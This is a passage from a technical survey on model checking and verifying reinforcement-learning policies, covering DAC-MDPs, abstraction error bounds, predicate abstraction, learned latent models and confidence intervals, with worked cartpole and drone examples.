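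Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a model that takes its states from recorded runs, because a grid quickly becomes impractical. Cutting each of the four ranges into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells, and 100 slices gives 100 million. Someone would still have to work out the transition probabilities between the cells. For an agent that plays video games from four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, a grid is hopeless. The model they used is the "Deep Averagers with Costs" MDP, or DAC-MDP, which Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced in *DeepAveragers*.

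### From records to a finite model

Each record contains a state sᵢ, the action aᵢ that the agent took there, the reward rᵢ and the next state sᵢ′. To predict what an action a does in a state s, the method finds the k records of the same action whose starting states are nearest to s. It then averages over them:

R̃(s, a) = (1/k) · Σ ( rᵢ − C · dᵢ )

T̃(s, a, s′) = (number of these k records that end in s′) / k

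Here dᵢ is the distance from s to the record's starting state. The cost factor C determines how much the model subtracts for relying on distant records.

A toy version of cartpole with only the pole's angle shows the calculation. The agent gets 1 point per step, and there are four records:

| Record | Angle before | Push | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0° | right | 1.2° |
| 2 | 2.4° | right | 1.5° |
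| 3 | 2.1° | left | 3.0° |
| 4 | 4.2° | left | 5.1° |

Suppose the pole leans 2.2° to the right, k = 2 and C = 1. For a push to the right, the neighbours are records 1 and 2, both 0.2° away. The model predicts a lean of 1.2° or 1.5°, each with probability 0.5, and a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For a push to the left, records 3 and 4 are 0.1° and 2.0° away, or 1.05° on average. The model predicts a lean of 3.0° or 5.1° and a reward of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, although a real push to the left would also earn 1 point.

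Every predicted next state is one in which some record ended. These states form the core, which has at most one state per record. Since no action leads out of the core, value iteration can solve it as an ordinary finite MDP. In any other state, the agent looks up the neighbours for each action and averages rᵢ − C · dᵢ plus the discounted value of the core state sᵢ′ over them. It takes the action with the highest average.

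Shrestha and colleagues solved core models with a million states in under 30 seconds on a graphics processor. A designer can therefore change the reward or the discount factor and solve the model again without retraining anything. In one simulated room, an agent could earn 1 point by reaching a box, which ended the run, or 0.02 points each time it bumped into a pillar. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new policy went to the box. With 0.995, it kept bumping into the pillar and scored 1.5. The agent's obligations would change in the same way, and a designer could see the change within seconds.

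### The cartpole experiment

For their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compiled a DAC-MDP from cartpole runs in which a policy pushed the cart at random. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and 5 transitions per action, for a total of more than three million transitions. They labelled each state with the quintiles of the pole's angle and the cart's position, then wrote 20 PCTL formulas about these labels. One formula sets a lower bound of 0.2 on the probability of an event involving the two outermost quintiles of the angle.

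Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked each formula as a strategic stit statement (the agent can guarantee it) and as a strategic obligation (the agent's optimal policies guarantee it). For the seven formulas whose times the paper reports, checking an obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor, and checking a strategic stit statement took 47 to 63 seconds. They think obligations were faster to check because the induced chain is much smaller, with fewer than 200,000 transitions.

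The experiment is evidence that the algorithm can handle a model of this size. It gives no information about what a cartpole agent ought to do, because the table does not show which formulas were true.

The meaning of a probability in this model is also unclear. Cartpole is deterministic unless someone adds noise, so from a given starting state, the true probability that a deterministic policy lets the pole lean into an outer fifth is either 0 or 1. The model has probabilities in between because the five neighbours started in slightly different states and ended in different places. A bound of 0.2 therefore partly measures how far apart the records are. With k = 1 the model would be deterministic too, but Shrestha and colleagues found that the resulting policies balanced the pole slightly less well.

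The labels may also depend on the recording, because a quintile usually contains a fifth of the data rather than a fifth of the range. Random pushes soon make the pole fall, so the records contain many steep angles. If a skilled policy had made the recordings, the outermost fifths would begin closer to upright, and the same formula would refer to different angles.

### Which policy the check covers

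The cartpole experiment does not support the claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that DAC-MDPs "accurately abstract neural decision policies". The data came from a random policy, and Storm checked the optimal policy that value iteration found in the compiled model. No trained network chose actions at either stage. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas timed their checks but did not compare the model's probabilities with those of the original system.

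A neural network can supply the coordinates in which the DAC-MDP method measures distance. Two screen images can differ in thousands of pixels and show nearly the same situation, so Shrestha and colleagues pass each image through a network and use the numbers from its second-to-last layer as the state. In their Atari video game experiments, this layer produced 16 numbers. They discard the last layer, which turns these numbers into a choice of action. They needed no network for cartpole, since the four physical quantities already make good coordinates.

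Their Atari results show how much the two policies can differ. They trained two kinds of network on recorded games, one to estimate the value of each action and one to imitate the recorded player, and built DAC-MDPs on the coordinates of each. On eight games with 100,000 records each, the policy from the DAC-MDP usually scored higher than the network that supplied its coordinates. In three games, however, the policies built on the imitating network were significantly worse than that network's own when the settings were not tuned. Even untrained networks with random weights often supplied coordinates good enough for a reasonable policy. This is a success for a method meant to find good policies, but a model whose optimal policy plays better or worse than the network does not reproduce the network's decisions.

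An engineer could use a DAC-MDP to check a trained network by replacing value iteration with the network's choices. The program would run the network on every core state and keep only the transitions for the action it selects. Storm would then check the network's policy in the approximate environment, much as COOL-MC does in an exact one. The records would need to include all of the network's inputs.

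The source of the data would matter more in that case. Shrestha and colleagues note that random runs are short. A network that balances the pole for a long time may let the cart drift to positions that few random runs reached, and the records nearest to those positions may be too far away to give good predictions.

Even the DAC-MDP's own policy can differ between the check and later use. A real cart is nearly always between core states. Shrestha and colleagues by default average over 11 neighbours to choose an action there, although they build the model with 5. Storm checks the choices in the core, and an agent that uses the larger neighbourhood may choose differently.

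### What the performance theorem bounds

Shrestha and colleagues prove a theorem about how well the compiled model's optimal policy π̃ performs in the real environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

V^π̃ ≥ V* − 2 · ( L · d̄max + Qmax · ε ) / (1 − γ), where ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2k) ).

V* is the best value any policy can achieve in the real environment. The product L · d̄max allows for the distance between a state and the records used to model it. Here d̄max is the largest average distance between a state and its k neighbours, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the values one step ahead change with distance. The product Qmax · ε allows for chance, since k records are a small sample of an action's possible outcomes. Qmax is the highest value in the compiled model, and M is the number of different sets of neighbours that can occur.

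With the paper's usual settings, the theorem guarantees nothing. Take k = 5, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05. Assume also that every state lies exactly on its records and that M is only 1, which are the most favourable values possible. Then

ε = √( ln 40 / 10 ) ≈ 0.61,

and the policy may lose 2 × 0.61 / 0.01, or about 121 times Qmax. If the agent gets 1 point for every step on which the pole stays up, no policy can be worth more than 100 or less than 0. With Qmax near 100, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is worth more than about −12,000.

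A realistic M increases the possible loss further. In four dimensions with 50,000 records, the paper's formula for the growth of M gives roughly 10¹⁶, which raises the possible loss to about 400 times Qmax. Even with M = 1, k would have to be about 7.4 million to reduce the allowance for chance to a tenth of Qmax, and the full cartpole datasets of 2020 had 100,000 records each. The policies did far better in experiments than the theorem guarantees, so the uninformative bound does not count against them, but a designer cannot cite it as a proof.

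The printed proof also has an error in how it treats the cost factor C. According to the proof, the penalty lowers both the smallest and the largest possible error of a value estimate by C · d̄max, so the range between them is unchanged and C cancels. But a state that lies exactly on its records gets no penalty, so the largest error does not fall that far if C is greater than L.

For a counterexample, suppose pushing right always earns 1 point, pushing left earns nothing, and only the next reward counts (γ = 0). Values do not change with the state, so L = 0. If the nearest records of pushing right are at distance 1 and C = 10, the model values pushing right at 1 − 10 = −9. It values pushing left, which has records close by, at about 0. The policy therefore pushes left and earns 1 point less than it could, although the theorem's bound on this loss is close to 0 with enough neighbours. Replacing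 2L with L + C when C > L corrects the bound.

Even a correct and tight bound on value would not determine whether a PCTL formula is true, because policies of nearly equal value can differ in safety, as the fined drone's two routes do. The theorem also compares two values in the real environment, rather than comparing an event's probability in the model with its real probability.

The drone without a fine shows how much these two probabilities can differ. Once it is over the river or the playground, it is one move from the hospital, and its expected reward is the same from either place. Suppose the neighbours cause the model to wrongly send long flights over the playground with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The long route still has its correct value of 8.0, but Storm computes the probability of avoiding the playground as 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the requirement fails.

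### A rare hazard among five neighbours

Suppose that an action fails 1% of the time in every state, and that the model predicts its result in each state from five independent records. In about 95% of states (0.99⁵), none of the five records shows a failure, so the model gives failure a probability of zero. In nearly all the others, exactly one record shows a failure, so the model gives it a probability of 20%. The model cannot represent 1%, because every transition probability is a multiple of one fifth.

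Shrestha and colleagues weight neighbours in inverse proportion to their distance, which can exaggerate the hazard further. If the record with the failure is at distance 0.1 and the other four are at 0.4, the failure has a weight of 10 and the others have a combined weight of 4 × 2.5 = 10, so a 1% hazard appears as 50%.

Small probability thresholds are uninformative in such a model. One of the cartpole formulas has a lower bound of 0.00001. With equal weights, each step has a probability of at least 0.2, so every seven-step path has a probability of at least 0.2⁷ = 0.0000128. If an event occurs on even one such path, its probability in the model exceeds the bound, however rare the event really is.

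The estimates are correct on average, since 20% in about one state out of twenty averages to 1%. A policy that ignored the hazard would therefore fail about as often in the model as in reality, if it passed through many states with separate records. But an optimal policy avoids the actions that look dangerous. Suppose all 15 actions in a state fail 1% of the time, and the reward penalises failure. On average, fewer than one of the 15 shows a failure in its five records, so value iteration can nearly always pick an action that appears safe. Storm would then calculate that the agent never fails. In reality, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

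The distance penalty does not prevent this, because it lowers the value of actions whose records are far away, and here the five records can be very close. A penalty for having so few records is missing.

Shrestha and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated room, where an agent could reach a box through a narrow passage lined with cones or take a longer way round. It lost 10 points if it touched a cone. The optimal policy of the compiled model usually chose the passage and scored 0.42 on average. Small errors in the model were enough to make an agent hit a cone now and then. When the researchers gave every step in the model a 10% chance of a random action, the new optimal policy took the long way and scored 0.72. A designer who had checked obligations on the original model would have found that the agent ought to take the passage.

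The method in *Trustworthy and Explainable Offline Reinforcement Learning by Inferring a Discrete-State Discrete-Action MDP* (Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) may encourage such optimism even more. It divides the state space into a small number of regions and counts how often the recorded runs pass from one region to another. The actions are whole policies identified in the data, so the agent never does anything very different from what some recorded controller would have done. This is a sensible precaution in an industrial plant. But a genetic algorithm chooses the regions to maximize the value of the resulting MDP. If one division hides a hazard, the search may select it for that reason. Steckelmacher and Nowé mention that bisimulation metrics can measure how closely such a model matches the original.

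Using more neighbours helps with rare events. The model needs 299 independent records of an action for a 95% chance that they contain at least one instance of a 1% hazard, and about 1,500 to estimate the hazard's probability to within half a percentage point. But the extra neighbours are farther away, where the action may have different effects. Shrestha and colleagues found that large values of k, the number of neighbours, hurt performance when the data were sparse.

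More data would allow a larger k without using more distant neighbours, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, also check PCTL formulas on a model estimated from samples, and prove that its transition probabilities approach the true ones. With n samples in d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)). Cartpole has four dimensions, so the rate is n^(−1/7), and halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

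Their result holds as n goes to infinity, and it requires conditions that the cartpole data would not meet. The sampled states must be spread uniformly, but states from random runs cluster around the starting position. The next state must also have a smooth probability density, which it lacks when the cart is deterministic.

### Obligations to stay near the data

The rewards in a DAC-MDP include the distance penalty, so an agent's obligations in the compiled model depend partly on where the data was collected.

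With the fine of 5 points, the two-route drone's long route is worth 7.5 and its short route 7.2. Suppose engineers replace the written model with recorded flights. The test pilots rarely flew the long route, so the records for setting out on it lie at an average distance of 0.4, while all the other records match exactly. With C = 1, that distance lowers the long route's value to 7.1. The short route becomes optimal, and the drone loses its obligation to avoid the playground, although neither the wind nor the designers' reward has changed.

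The penalty can also create an obligation. Without it, the short route is worth 8.7 and the long one 8.0. If the records for the short route lie at an average distance of 0.8, its value falls to 7.9, and the drone ought to take the long route. This obligation would disappear as soon as someone recorded more short flights, so it doesn't show that the reward already protects the children.

Changing the units can have the same effect. Converting a distance from 0.4 kilometres to 400 metres makes the penalty a thousand times larger unless someone adjusts C. In cartpole, the distance combines a position, an angle and two speeds, and their relative scale also determines which records count as neighbours. When a network supplies the coordinates, its training sets the scale, so it can indirectly change the obligations of a DAC-MDP.

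In their 2020 cartpole tests, Shrestha and colleagues got extremely poor policies without the penalty (C = 0), because value iteration exploited the parts of the model with little data. With a very large C, the policy stayed as close as it could to the recorded transitions, which worked when the recordings came from a well-trained policy but failed when they came from random or mixed policies. Between these extremes, performance depended little on C, and they suggest a value roughly the size of the rewards. The choice of C within that range may still change a model-checking verdict.

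Checking an obligation takes under half a minute, so a designer can repeat the check with several values of C and see whether the answer stays the same. Storm can also compute the expected total penalty along the final chain. If that total is larger than the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, the obligation may come from the records rather than from the reward.

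## Abstract models with bounded error

The probability that Storm computes on a DAC-MDP may be too high or too low, and the model doesn't show which. Other researchers build abstract models and prove either a bound on the size of the error or only its direction. Knowing the direction is enough to check many requirements.

An abstraction is sound for a requirement if the system meets the requirement whenever the abstract model does. Most sound abstractions are over-approximations, meaning they contain every behaviour of the system and perhaps some extra ones. If the worst behaviour in the abstract model meets the requirement, so does the worst behaviour of the system.

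### Why a "no" may be spurious

Suppose the drone has a motor failure on each move with probability 0.02 in calm districts and 0.10 in gusty ones. It must complete three moves without a failure with probability at least 0.75. An abstraction merges all the districts into one state and keeps only the range of the failure rate, from 0.02 to 0.10. The probability of completing three moves without a failure then lies between 0.90³ = 0.729 and 0.98³ ≈ 0.941. The threshold of 0.75 is inside this range, so we cannot tell from the abstract model whether the drone meets the requirement.

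A checker that considers only the worst case answers "no", because 0.729 is below 0.75. The real answer depends on how many of the three moves the drone can make in gusty districts:

| Moves in gusty districts | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 |
| 1 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.794 |
| 3 | 0.729 |

If some flight can stay in gusty districts for all three moves, the "no" is correct. If the wind always carries the drone into a calm district after one or two moves, the real probability is at least 0.794 and the "no" is spurious. In that case, the abstract model contains a flight with three gusty moves only because it does not record whether the drone is in a gusty or calm district.

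The remedy is to split the merged state into a calm one and a gusty one and check again. Computer scientists call this refinement, and they usually automate it with a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The checker finds a violation in the abstract model, and a program tests whether the real system can behave that way. If it can, the answer is still "no". Otherwise, the program splits states to rule out that violation, and the checker runs again.

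Merging loses more precision over longer runs. After ten moves, the range in the example is 0.349 to 0.817, more than twice as wide as after three. Marzari and colleagues report that the over-approximation also gets looser over longer time horizons in methods that follow a neural controller's possible states through time.

An abstraction can also omit behaviour if it records the omitted probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* does this for a network that generates manufacturing plans one operation at a time. At each step, the program drops continuations with a probability below 0.5% and moves their probability to a separate state. The remaining plans keep their true probabilities, so the chance of a valid plan in the pruned chain is a lower bound on the real chance. Adding all the dropped probability gives an upper bound. The program narrows the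 gap between the bounds by restoring the dropped branches with the most probability.

The same lower bound can show that a violation is possible but cannot rule one out. If the pruned chain contains a plan with its operations in the wrong order, the network can produce that plan, but if the chain contains no such plan, the dropped branches still might. An abstraction is therefore sound for some requirements and not others, so an engineer has to know which kind a requirement is.

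### Regions of a continuous state space

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies over-approximation to trained networks that balance a pendulum or a cartpole. A checker could follow the network for a few steps from a single starting state and get a finite chain, much as COOL-MC does. But the pole may start anywhere within a range of angles and speeds, which gives infinitely many chains. Gross and Spieker draw the same contrast, noting that their own tool checks one policy in an explicitly written MDP, while Bacci and Parker look for safe regions of starting states.

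Their program, MOSAIC, uses boxes as abstract states. A box might contain all states in which the pole leans between 2° and 3° and turns at between 0° and 5° per second. The program builds the abstract model as follows:

1. It divides the box into parts on which the network always chooses the same action. Like the step-wise tools, it bounds the network's outputs and halves the box wherever the bounds leave the choice open.
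2. For each part, it uses the equations of motion to compute a new box that contains every state the action can lead to. The new box usually also contains some states that the pole cannot reach.
3. It adds the probabilities of faults. In the experiments, each action ran twice by mistake with probability 0.2.
4. It continues from the new boxes until it reaches the time limit. It counts any box that overlaps a failure state as a failure.

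The result is a finite MDP in which the choices at each box are its parts. These choices represent uncertainty about the agent's exact position in the box, rather than actions the agent takes. The model checker PRISM computes the highest failure probability over all choices, and Bacci and Parker prove that the true failure probability from any real state in the starting box is no higher.

On the pendulum, the model had about 160,000 states for a time limit of seven steps. Fifty rounds of refinement raised this to about 225,000 and identified more starting regions from which failure is impossible within the limit. The cartpole model had up to 75,000 states. The program ran for roughly 50 minutes on the pendulum and 30 on cartpole. A step in the standard cartpole simulator lasts 0.02 seconds, so seven steps cover only 0.14 seconds of balancing. A DAC-MDP of cartpole has no such time limit,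 but no theorem bounds its error.

A stochastic policy needs a different model because its action probabilities can change continuously across a box, and splitting the box cannot make them constant. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The ranges here come from merging states whose behaviour is known exactly. Such ranges can also represent uncertainty from limited data, which is a separate problem.

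To find the ranges, the program computes the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action within a region, using mixed-integer programming. It then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose a network that drives a car gives "brake" a score between 1.0 and 1.4 and "accelerate" a score between 0.2 and 0.6. Braking is most likely when its own score is highest and the other is lowest:

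e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.77.

With the opposite extremes, the probability is e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.60. The paper's formula uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the score itself. This is presumably a misprint, since it would give an upper limit of 0.65 here, which the network might exceed.

The model checker then works backwards from the time limit and picks the worst probabilities in each range. If braking leads to a region where the risk of a crash is at most 0.1, and accelerating leads to one where it is at most 0.5, the risk in the current region is at most

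0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The program refines a region until no action's probability varies within it by more than a chosen spread. In one experiment, a network controls a car that starts 3 to 10 metres behind another car. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the network's car starts at 26 to 32. The table shows some of the upper bounds on the probability of a collision within seven steps:

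| Shape of the regions | Spread allowed | New regions absorbed into older ones | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound, so the collision risk from any permitted start is at most 0.031, the smallest value. A designer who required a risk of at most 0.05 and stopped after half an hour would have rejected a controller that passes. The difference was even larger on a task where the network must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With one group of settings, rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63, while octagons proved that the ball never stops.

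This method abstracts both the policy and the environment, and it requires the network's weights and exact equations for the environment. The bound covers every state in the starting region, including states that no test run would have visited, but only over a short horizon. For an inverted pendulum, Bacci and Parker obtained a bound of 0.057 over six steps, and runs with finer settings exceeded their three-hour limit.

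### Grouping states by conditions

Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions they satisfy, instead of by location. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted it to neural policies for planning problems whose states consist of whole numbers, such as the positions of tiles in a sliding puzzle. A person supplies the conditions, called predicates, and each combination of true and false values is one abstract state.

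The abstract model has a transition from A to B if there is at least one real state in A where the network chooses an action that leads to B. In the paper's example, x and y are numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action subtracts 1 from x. This action can make the predicate false only when x equals y, such as when both are 1, so the transition from true to false disappears if the network always chooses another action in those states. To determine whether a transition exists, a solver such as Marabou searches for a real state in A where the network chooses an action that leads to B.

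If no path in the abstract model leads from a starting state to an unsafe state, no real run does either. In an eight-tile puzzle where moves could fail and certain tile positions counted as unsafe, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. The other 61 may also be safe, but the method did not prove it. A program that listed every state the policies could reach ran out of memory on every problem except a small racetrack.

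The 2022 version used no probabilities and required the policy to survive every possible outcome. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also criticised it for needing hand-written predicates, access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task.

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann removed the manual work by generating the predicates through refinement. A violation can be spurious because the actions on the abstract path cannot follow one another in the real system, or because they can but the network would not choose them. Suppose an abstract state contains two real states, with x = 2 and x = 4, and the network chooses a dangerous action only when x = 4. If the real run always arrives with x = 2, the violation is spurious. The program then adds the predicate x < 4, which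 separates the two states.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) introduced probabilities. A violation is now a set of runs whose combined probability exceeds a limit, so it can be spurious in another way. For example, the limit might be 0.2 and the abstract model might contain two unsafe runs with a probability of 0.15 each, which together exceed the limit. But if one is possible only from starting state A and the other only from starting state B, the real risk is 0.15 from either state, and the policy passes. The program responds by adding predicates that separate A from B.

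The method tests whether unsafe runs are real, so it produces a lower bound on the worst-case risk as well as an upper one. Unlike the analyses by Bacci and Parker and a 2025 study by Yang and others, it also covers runs of any length. Vinzent and colleagues tried it on 32 combinations of planning problem and network, allowing 12 hours for each. In one problem, a network stacks four blocks, some of which may drop onto the table, and having too many blocks on the table is unsafe. For the largest network there, with two layers of 64 neurons, the method took about two hours to bound the worst-case risk between 0.17 and 0.19. This proves that the policy meets a risk limit of 0.2 but violates a limit of 0.15.

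The program reached its target precision on 16 of the 32 combinations. On ten of those 16, the lower bound was at least 0.95, which proved that the policy was almost certain to fail from the worst starting state. On another ten combinations, the program ran out of time or memory with a range of 0.1 to 1, which is nearly useless. When Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of general-purpose checkers, only Storm solved any cases, and it solved one.

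Like MOSAIC's, these bounds hold for every permitted starting state and need an exact model of the environment, here including its transition probabilities. The solver uses the network's exact decisions, so only states are merged. Refinement always ends because the number of states is finite and the program can, in the worst case, separate them all. However, it may not finish within the 12-hour limit.

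### Learned latent models

Both of these methods work only if someone can write down the environment's dynamics. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez developed a method that instead learns the abstract model from the agent's interactions. An encoder network assigns each real state to one of a finite set of latent states. The method also learns the transition probabilities and rewards between latent states, and distils the original policy into a simpler one that acts on latent states. A model checker can then analyse the distilled policy in the latent model.

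The theory behind the error bounds uses bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states behave. For a fixed policy, one such metric is

d(s, t) = | r(s) − r(t) | + γ · W(s, t).

Here r is the expected reward on the next move, and W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must be shifted to turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of t. Two states at distance zero earn the same rewards now and at every later step. In general, the values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them.

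The drone without a fine can serve as an example, with γ = 0.9. Suppose it flies the short route from two depots. From depot s the wind carries it over the playground with probability 0.3, and from depot t with probability 0.1. The distance follows in three steps:

- From the playground, the next move earns 9, while the hospital earns nothing more. Both lead to the hospital, so the distance between them is 9.
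- To match the next states of the two depots, one has to shift a probability of 0.2 from the playground to the hospital, so W = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.
- The next move earns 6.0 on average from s and 8.0 from t, so d(s, t) = 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 3.62.

The real values are 8.43 and 8.81, which differ by 0.38, so the bound is correct but almost ten times the actual difference. The metric adds the two differences, but here the second largely cancels the first because a drone over the playground collects its reward one move later.

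One judges a learned model by comparing real states with the latent states that represent them. Because the dynamics are unknown, the comparison has to use recorded transitions, from which one can estimate an average error over the states the agent visited. For a fixed policy, an average can be enough, as a simpler measure than d shows. Let the error at a state be the largest amount by which the latent model misstates the probability of any set of next latent states. If the average error along the policy's real runs is e, the probability of an event within k steps differs between model and reality by at most k · e. With an average error of 0.001 and 100 steps, the difference is at most 0.1. If Storm computes that the distilled policy avoids the playground with probability 0.88, the real probability is at least 0.78, and a requirement of 0.75 holds. With an average error of 0.002, the lower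 limit would be 0.68, which would not settle whether the policy meets the requirement.

That argument applies only to the policy that produced the average, and only from its usual starting states. A model can have an average error of 0.001 and still be completely wrong on one visit in a thousand. The average would give no useful bound for a policy that went to the badly modelled place on every flight.

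In the experiments of *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), distillation was up to ten times faster than with the group's earlier method, variational MDPs, and gave better abstractions overall. The distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better. This helps engineers who are willing to deploy the distilled policy, but, as with a DAC-MDP's own policy, the verdict does not apply to the network they first trained.

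In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that current estimates of abstraction error are too conservative and too static. They often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. Both assumptions fail when the policy keeps changing. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely used shortcut as a better route. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent learns and marking such routes as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test it.

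### From one policy to the optimal ones

A designer can use these bounds directly to check whether a trained network satisfies a requirement. A strategic obligation is harder to check because it depends on every optimal policy, and those policies have to be identified from the abstraction. Bacci and Parker's models have no rewards. Their abstractions, like those of Vinzent and colleagues, also omit the actions the network does not choose, so they cannot show whether another policy would get more reward.

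An abstract model that keeps all the actions and rewards can support a sound check for obligations. It would extend the earlier check that keeps tied actions:

1. For each abstract state and action, compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of taking that action and choosing as well as possible afterwards.
2. Delete an action only if its upper bound is below the lower bound of another action in the same abstract state.
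3. Check the formula in the worst case over all the remaining actions and all the probabilities in their ranges.

An action deleted in step 2 is worse than some alternative in every real state that the abstract state contains, so no optimal policy uses it. Step 3 therefore covers every optimal policy, and if the formula holds for all the policies it covers, the agent has the obligation.

With the fine of 5 points, the drone's long route is worth 7.5 and its short route 7.2. If the abstraction determines each value to within 0.1, the ranges are 7.4 to 7.6 and 7.1 to 7.3, so step 2 deletes the short route. Even if the abstraction shows only that the long route avoids the playground with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, that is enough to establish the drone's obligation to avoid it with probability at least 0.75. If the values are accurate only to within 0.2, the ranges overlap and the short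 route stays in the model. The short route avoids the playground with probability 0.7, so the check fails even though the drone has the obligation.

The values therefore have to be accurate to better than 0.15 points, or 2% of the long route's value. The modelled probability of avoiding the playground can be 0.15 too low, a sixth of its true value, before the verdict changes. Small errors in reward add up over long runs, so with γ = 0.99, the modelled reward for each step would have to be accurate to 0.0015 points.

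Refinement may never settle a tie. With the fine of 3.5 points, the two routes tie and the drone has no obligation. As long as the two values have any uncertainty, the check cannot show whether the short route is optimal. It can prove from the ranges that there is no obligation only if every remaining policy violates the formula, and the long route satisfies it. Splitting states helps only if it eventually yields the exact values, as it can in a finite model.

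An average error bound does not justify step 2, because deleting an action requires a bound on its value in that state. As with DAC-MDPs, an optimal policy for the learned model may rely on the actions with the least data. In Delgrange's warehouse, checking the learned model could show both that the robot ought to take the shortcut and that the shortcut avoids collisions. Both results would occur because the model is missing the forklifts, so their agreement would not be evidence for either.

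## What a check guarantees when the environment is uncertain

Suppose Storm computes that the drone avoids the playground with probability 0.9 on the long route. The model includes the remaining 0.1 because wind will push some flights off course, and nobody can know in advance which ones. But the 0.1 may be wrong, for instance because someone estimated it on a few calm afternoons. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain the difference with a coin. The next toss is random even to someone who knows the coin's bias. The bias is fixed but may be unknown, and more tosses reduce that uncertainty. A PCTL verdict accounts only for the randomness in the model, because the checker treats every transition probability as exact.

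Averaging over uncertain probabilities can hide a violation. Suppose the designers think that long flights cross the playground with probability either 0.02 or 0.38. If they use the average, 0.2, the drone avoids the playground with probability 0.8 and passes the check. But if the true probability is 0.38, every flight avoids the playground with a probability of only 0.62, and the whole fleet violates the requirement. Checking whether the requirement holds throughout the range from 0.02 to 0.38 is safer.

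### From recorded flights to intervals

Engineers can get such a range from data. If they record 100 flights on the long route and 90 avoid the playground, the observed share is 0.9, but the true probability may be lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to sampled runs, which gives the interval

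p̂ ± ρ, where ρ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and δ is the error probability that the engineers accept. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so 100 flights give ρ ≈ 0.136. The interval starts at 0.764, which is above 0.75, so the requirement holds with 95% confidence. With 45 successes in 50 flights, the share is the same but ρ is 0.192. The interval then starts at 0.708, which is below 0.75, so 50 flights are not enough to decide whether the requirement holds at that confidence.

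The 95% refers to how often the method works. If many teams recorded flights and computed intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any probability, which makes its intervals wider than they need to be. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) prefers it because its intervals are typically tighter. For 45 successes in 50 flights, its interval starts at 0.782, so the same data are now enough to answer the question. Engineers have to choose the method before they look at the data, or they could pick whichever gives the answer they want.

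Both methods assume that the flights are independent and that the crossing probability is the same each time. Fifty flights in one calm week have similar weather, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of flights spread over a year.

A model usually has many unknown transitions, and all the intervals have to be right at once, so the standard approach divides δ equally among them. The data needed per interval grows slowly with the number of transitions, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 unknown transitions, each interval needs less than three times as much data to keep the width it would have with the full δ.

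### The cost of looking twice

After 50 flights with an inconclusive result, a team will naturally record 50 more and compute a new interval from all 100. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be higher. A team that keeps adding flights until the interval looks good is repeating an experiment until it likes the result. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the usual intervals are recomputed forever, it can be certain that at least one will exclude the true probability. They found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from samples, where it invalidates the correctness proofs.

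The simplest fix is to divide the error probability among the checks. If the first check gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. But under this rule, 90 successes in 100 flights at the second check give an interval that starts at 0.741, so we again can't tell whether the policy meets the requirement. Confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes simultaneously, lose less precision because they take into account that the 100 flights include the first 50. In experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, a tool based on confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

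### Checking every model in the range

With these intervals, the drone's model becomes an interval MDP, and the worst-case check is much the same as the one Bacci and Parker used for grouped states. A checker of this kind is called robust, and it solves the equation

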